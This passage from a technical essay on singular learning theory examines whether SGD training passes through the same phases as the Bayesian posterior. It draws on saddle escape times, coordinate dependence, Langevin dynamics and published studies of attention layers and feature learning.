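The posterior moves straight from A to B at about n = 215. Phase C never holds the most mass, because B has a lower loss and a lower LLC than C. But suppose that C lies between A and B in parameter space, and that A and C are shallow minima that SGD can leave through gradient noise. SGD would then typically go from A to C to B. The move from A to C has a critical sample size of about 3,230. The move from C to B lowers both the loss and the LLC, so it has no critical sample size, and the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is false for this run. A theorem would have to show that the loss functions of real networks do not have such arrangements, perhaps because solutions of intermediate loss also have intermediate complexity.

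Even a complete map of the free energy does not show which way a training run moves. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derive the posterior for a single attention layer that must copy the previous token at every position. They reduce the attention pattern to two numbers: how strongly the layer attends evenly to the whole sequence, and how strongly it attends to the previous token. The negative log-posterior forms a landscape over these two numbers, and its lowest point is the pattern the posterior favours for a given number of training sequences. When they plotted training runs on this landscape, the runs did not follow its slope. Training moves the individual weights, and many settings of the weights produce the same attention pattern.

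### How long a run waits at a saddle

Critical sample sizes depend on losses, LLCs and constants. The time a run spends on a plateau also depends on where the run started.

Suppose that a plateau surrounds a saddle, and that the network's distance from the saddle along the downhill direction grows at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. After time t the distance is

x(t) = x(0) e^{0.1t}

A run that starts at a distance of 0.01 from the saddle takes 46 units of time to reach a distance of 1, while a run that starts at 0.0001 takes 92. Both runs leave the same saddle for the same destination, so the transition has the same critical sample size in both. An n(t) that fits one run is therefore wrong for the other by a factor of two in time.

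One could include the starting distance in the formula for n(t), but this stops working when a network learns several features. Suppose that feature u has an escape rate of 0.1 and feature v has a rate of 0.15, that the two do not interact, and that the network has learned a feature when its distance reaches 1:

| Start of u | Start of v | Time to learn u | Time to learn v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 46 | 31 |
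| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 46 | 61 |

Two random seeds could easily produce these two rows, in which the features come in opposite orders. The posterior has only one order, so at least one of the runs must differ from it. A theorem could avoid this mismatch by assuming that all features start at about the same distance, or that their escape rates differ so much that the starting distances don't matter.

### Changing the coordinates changes the run but not the posterior

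A change of coordinates can also reverse the order, even if the starting network stays the same. If we write u as 2u′ and train u′ instead, the network can still represent exactly the same functions. If the prior changes to match, the posterior gives every set of functions the same probability as before, at every sample size. The LLC is also unchanged, because stretching a region by a constant factor does not change the rate at which its volume shrinks.

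Gradient flow does change. The loss is twice as steep in u′ as in u, and any change in u′ changes u by twice as much, so u now moves four times as fast. In the first row of the table, the network would learn u after about 12 units of time instead of 46. It would therefore learn u before v, even though the starting function and the posterior are the same.

This rules out any general theorem that predicts the order of phases in a training run from only the posterior over functions and the LLCs. A theorem that predicts the order must also refer to particular coordinates, for example the standard parameters and initial weights of one architecture. Natural gradient descent avoids this problem when its steps are small, because its path does not depend on the coordinates. This may be partly why Ollivier could prove that it is exactly equivalent to a Bayesian filter. But natural gradient descent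 requires inverting the Fisher information matrix, which is impossible at a singular solution.

### A saddle has no LLC in the usual sense

Watanabe's formula needs each phase to contain a point of lowest loss, and a saddle cannot be that point.

The definition of the LLC also fails at a saddle, because the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is less than ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero with ε. Near the saddle of u² − v², half of the surrounding area has a lower loss than the saddle, so the volume approaches that half as ε goes to zero. The exponent of ε, which gives the LLC at a minimum, is therefore zero here. Counting half a unit for each curved direction, as one can at a minimum, would give 1, and counting only the direction in which the loss rises would give 1/2. Each of these numbers could serve as a complexity, but no theorem connects any of them to the posterior the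 way Watanabe's theorem does for minima.

One possible way around this is that, at small sample sizes, the posterior hardly distinguishes a gentle saddle from a flat region. If the escape rate is 0.1, gradient flow has lowered the loss by 0.05 at a distance of 1 from the saddle. A parameter at that distance has only e^{0.5}, or about 1.6, times the likelihood of the saddle at n = 10, but e^{50} times at n = 1,000. A region around the saddle could therefore act as a phase when n is small and stop being one as n grows, which would give the plateau a Bayesian counterpart. But the theorem would then concern sample sizes around 10, where a formula for large n is least reliable.

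### Early transitions and finite sample sizes

The terms that the free energy formula omits matter less when a transition happens at a larger sample size. Including the prior raises Chen and colleagues' predicted critical sample size from 327 to 380 for the autoencoder's step from four reproduced features to five. An error in the constants shifts the critical sample size by a fraction that depends on the size of the error relative to Δλ log n, so the fraction is smaller when the difference in complexity, Δλ, or the sample size is larger.

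Some early transitions exist only because the constants differ between phases. In one of the autoencoder's transitions from one feature to two, the loss falls by 0.049 and the estimated LLC rises by about 0.1. With equal constants, the critical sample size would have to satisfy n / log n = 2.0, which is impossible because n / log n is never below 2.72 for n above 1. The predicted critical sample size of 14 exists only because the prior penalises the more accurate solution. Chen and colleagues call the evidence for this transition inconclusive, because at such a small n the prediction is very sensitive to both the LLCs and the constants.

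A theorem that covered a whole training run would therefore need explicit bounds on the terms that Watanabe's expansion leaves out, and bounds that hold at the sample sizes where the early transitions occur.

### Langevin dynamics reaches the posterior at one sample size

Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added Gaussian noise) provably samples the tempered posterior for the dataset, given small steps, weight decay and enough time. But the proof covers the end of training at one fixed n, and does not show that the run passes through the posteriors for smaller samples on the way. A run that starts from a single point has no spread at first and gains it from the noise, whereas the posterior starts as wide as the prior and narrows as n grows.

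Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, sort theories of how networks learn features into two groups. Dynamical theories follow the network through training, usually with complicated equations. Static theories describe the distribution that Langevin dynamics finally reaches. Göring and colleagues take the static approach to two-layer networks that learn sparse parities. They approximate the posterior by letting each neuron respond to the average effect of all the others. In this approximation, the network's output has no component along the target function until the noise falls below a critical level or the dataset grows past a critical size, and then the component rises abruptly.

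They prove the transition for the noise level and give a formula for the critical value. Their likelihood uses the average error over the dataset, divided by the noise level, so the noise level takes the place of 1/(nβ). They have therefore proven a phase transition in nβ, although only for an approximate posterior. But nβ stays fixed during each of their training runs, so seeing the other side of the transition requires training another network with less noise.

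Lavie and colleagues point out that the limits of long training and vanishing noise "do not necessarily commute". A run with some noise eventually escapes from any local minimum, but a run with none can stay in one forever. So even if ordinary training is treated as Langevin dynamics with very little noise, it need not end where the posterior with very little noise concentrates.

A loss with two minima shows how far apart the limits can be. Let the better minimum be 0.05 lower than the worse one, and let the barrier between them rise 0.2 above the worse one. At temperature T, the better minimum has about e^{0.05/T} times the posterior mass of the worse one, and a run that starts in the worse one needs a time of about e^{0.2/T} to leave, apart from constant factors:

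| Temperature T | Mass of the better minimum relative to the worse | Time to leave the worse minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 150 | 490 million |
| 0.005 | 22,000 | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| 0 | all of it | never |

As the noise falls, the posterior concentrates more on the better minimum, but the run becomes less likely to reach it. The same happens with more data. If T stands for 1/n, the first three rows describe posteriors on 50, 100 and 200 samples, and Langevin dynamics takes longest to reach the one on 200 samples, which is the most concentrated of the three.

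Lavie and colleagues nevertheless found that networks trained with Adam, a standard variant of SGD, agreed closely with their posterior. With the usual softmax attention, which forces the attention weights to add up to one, every run reached the global minimum, and both the trained networks and the posterior jumped from even attention to copying at about 300 training sequences. For linear attention, which omits this constraint, they trained ten networks at each dataset size and reported only the runs that reached the global minimum. The agreement for linear attention is therefore conditional on the runs not getting stuck, and a theorem would have to prove that they don't. Both comparisons also use networks at the end of training and vary the amount of data between them, so the results don't describe the path of a single run.

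### Why many researchers still expect a link

Despite these gaps, critical points shape both training runs and the posterior, and degenerate ones have an especially strong effect. If the distance x from a saddle grows at a rate of 0.1x³ instead of 0.1x, because the loss is flatter there, a run that starts at 0.01 needs about 50,000 units of time to reach a distance of 1 instead of 46. This flatness also increases the volume of parameters with nearly the same loss, and with it the posterior mass at moderate sample sizes. The same geometry can therefore slow a training run near a saddle and concentrate the posterior there. But it doesn't make the time the run spends there correspond to the range of sample sizes over which the posterior stays concentrated. Starting at 0.0001 would lengthen the run's stay at the flatter saddle to about 500 million units without changing the posterior.

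Göring and colleagues found another sign of common structure. Their approximation predicted when learning would begin but greatly underestimated how fast networks improved afterwards, and they attribute the difference to competition between neurons. Neurons that happen to be better aligned with the target receive larger updates. As these neurons reduce the error, the others receive a weaker signal, and weight decay dominates their updates. This competition happens during training, but its effects remain in the final posterior, where a few neurons align strongly with the target and most do not. When Göring and colleagues let the prior's width adapt separately to each input, the theory matched the networks' test error. So a static description can capture some effects of the dynamics, at least when Langevin noise has had time to act.

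The regression transformers that Carroll and colleagues study first approach ridge regression, then abandon it and end up memorising their tasks. A preference for simplicity could explain only the first stage, and a preference for accuracy only the second. Carroll and colleagues therefore postulate a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that shifts during training. They call it "akin to" the one in the posterior, but do not derive it from SGD. The kernel regression of Turnbull and Simon also weakens their argument, because it goes through the same two stages merely by learning simple polynomials first.

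The attention layer allows a rough test of how closely the effects of training time resemble those of sample size. As the dataset grows, linear attention under the posterior first makes no use of the context, then attends to all of it evenly, and finally attends to the previous token. Lavie and colleagues point out that two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains go through similar stages over time. They first use no information from the context, then how often each token occurs, and then which token follows which.

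The stages occur in the same order in training and in the posterior, but a single conversion from training steps to samples may not fit both stages. With a fixed vocabulary and long sequences of length L, the number of training sequences at which the posterior begins to use the context does not depend on L, and the number at which it begins to copy grows as L^{3/2}. Lavie and colleagues cite a study of a simplified linear transformer in which the two corresponding stages take training times proportional to L and L². To match both stages at every length, n(t) would have to stay constant as t grows for the earlier stage but grow as t^{3/4} for the later one, so it would have to depend on L as well as t. The two studies use different networks and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. Calculating both sets of exponents for one network would make it exact.

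### The dispute over the Bayesian reading

Some critics accept that SGD may resemble posterior sampling but doubt that the resemblance is useful. In an online debate, one critic assumed for the sake of argument that training draws a network from the posterior, and asked what one could learn from this that direct tests of the network would not show. The same critic offered another explanation for learning in stages. If a capability needs several components, each component receives little gradient until the others are in place, which produces an S-shaped learning curve. A large network would have many overlapping curves of this kind, spread over much of training, so dividing the run into phases might mean very little.

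A mathematician who works on the theory replied that the free energy formula had led to a prediction in mid-2023 that the LLC should fall during some stages of training while the loss stays roughly constant. Hoogland and colleagues then found stages with a falling LLC in both of their transformers. This supports using the theory to decide what to measure, since it is hard to see why anyone would otherwise have looked for complexity to fall without a matching drop in loss. It is weaker evidence for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which such a stage can occur only if the constants differ by enough in the right direction.

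Another participant objected that a large region of good solutions is no help if local updates cannot reach it. The same participant thought that small steps were a poor reason to doubt sudden transitions under SGD. A short movement in parameter space can completely change what a network does, so the abruptness of Bayesian transitions is less of a difference than it first appears. That seems right and answers an objection about speed, but it doesn't explain the order or timing of the transitions.

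### Partial theorems that look attainable

The easiest case is probably Langevin dynamics with slowly falling noise. If a barrier has height b, a run at a given value of nβ needs a time of about e^{nβb} to cross it. A schedule that raises nβ slowly enough for the run to keep crossing can therefore reach, by time t, at most about

nβ ≈ log(t) / b

With barriers of 0.01, nβ could reach about 1,380 in a million units of time. In the invented example, phase B overtakes phase A at nβ = 1,457, which would take about 2.1 million units with barriers of 0.01 and about 4.5 × 10^12 with barriers of 0.02. Under this schedule, the run would pass through the phases in the posterior's order, and time would replace sample size through an explicit increasing function. But the experimenter has to impose the cooling and know or bound the height of the barriers in advance. Ordinary SGD has no such schedule,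 and its gradient noise differs between directions.

A theorem about noiseless training might be possible for small products of weights. Suppose that a network represents each feature as a product ab, where the correct value is s, and that the loss for the feature is (s − ab)²/2. If a and b start near zero, gradient flow leaves the saddle at a rate of s, so the time to learn the feature is proportional to 1/s. Learning the feature lowers the loss by s²/2, so the posterior picks it up once ns² is large enough, which requires a sample size roughly proportional to 1/s². A feature with half the strength takes twice the time and four times the data. Both learners therefore acquire the features from strongest to weakest, and

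n(t) ∝ t²

apart from logarithms. A proof would have to assume that the features do not interact and that they all start about equally far from zero. It would also have to handle the saddle at a = b = 0 directly, since Watanabe's formula does not cover it.

For nonlinear networks, the theories of Hennick and De Baerdemacker and of Zhang and colleagues do not cover the transition itself. The attention layer may be a better candidate for a theorem, because Lavie and colleagues have already calculated where its posterior changes phase. The remaining steps are to solve gradient flow for the same layer, from standard initial weights, and to compare the sequence of training stages with the sequence of posterior phases. A proof that the two orders differ for some choice of vocabulary and sequence length would also be a theorem, and would refute the strong version for a very small but real part of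 a transformer.
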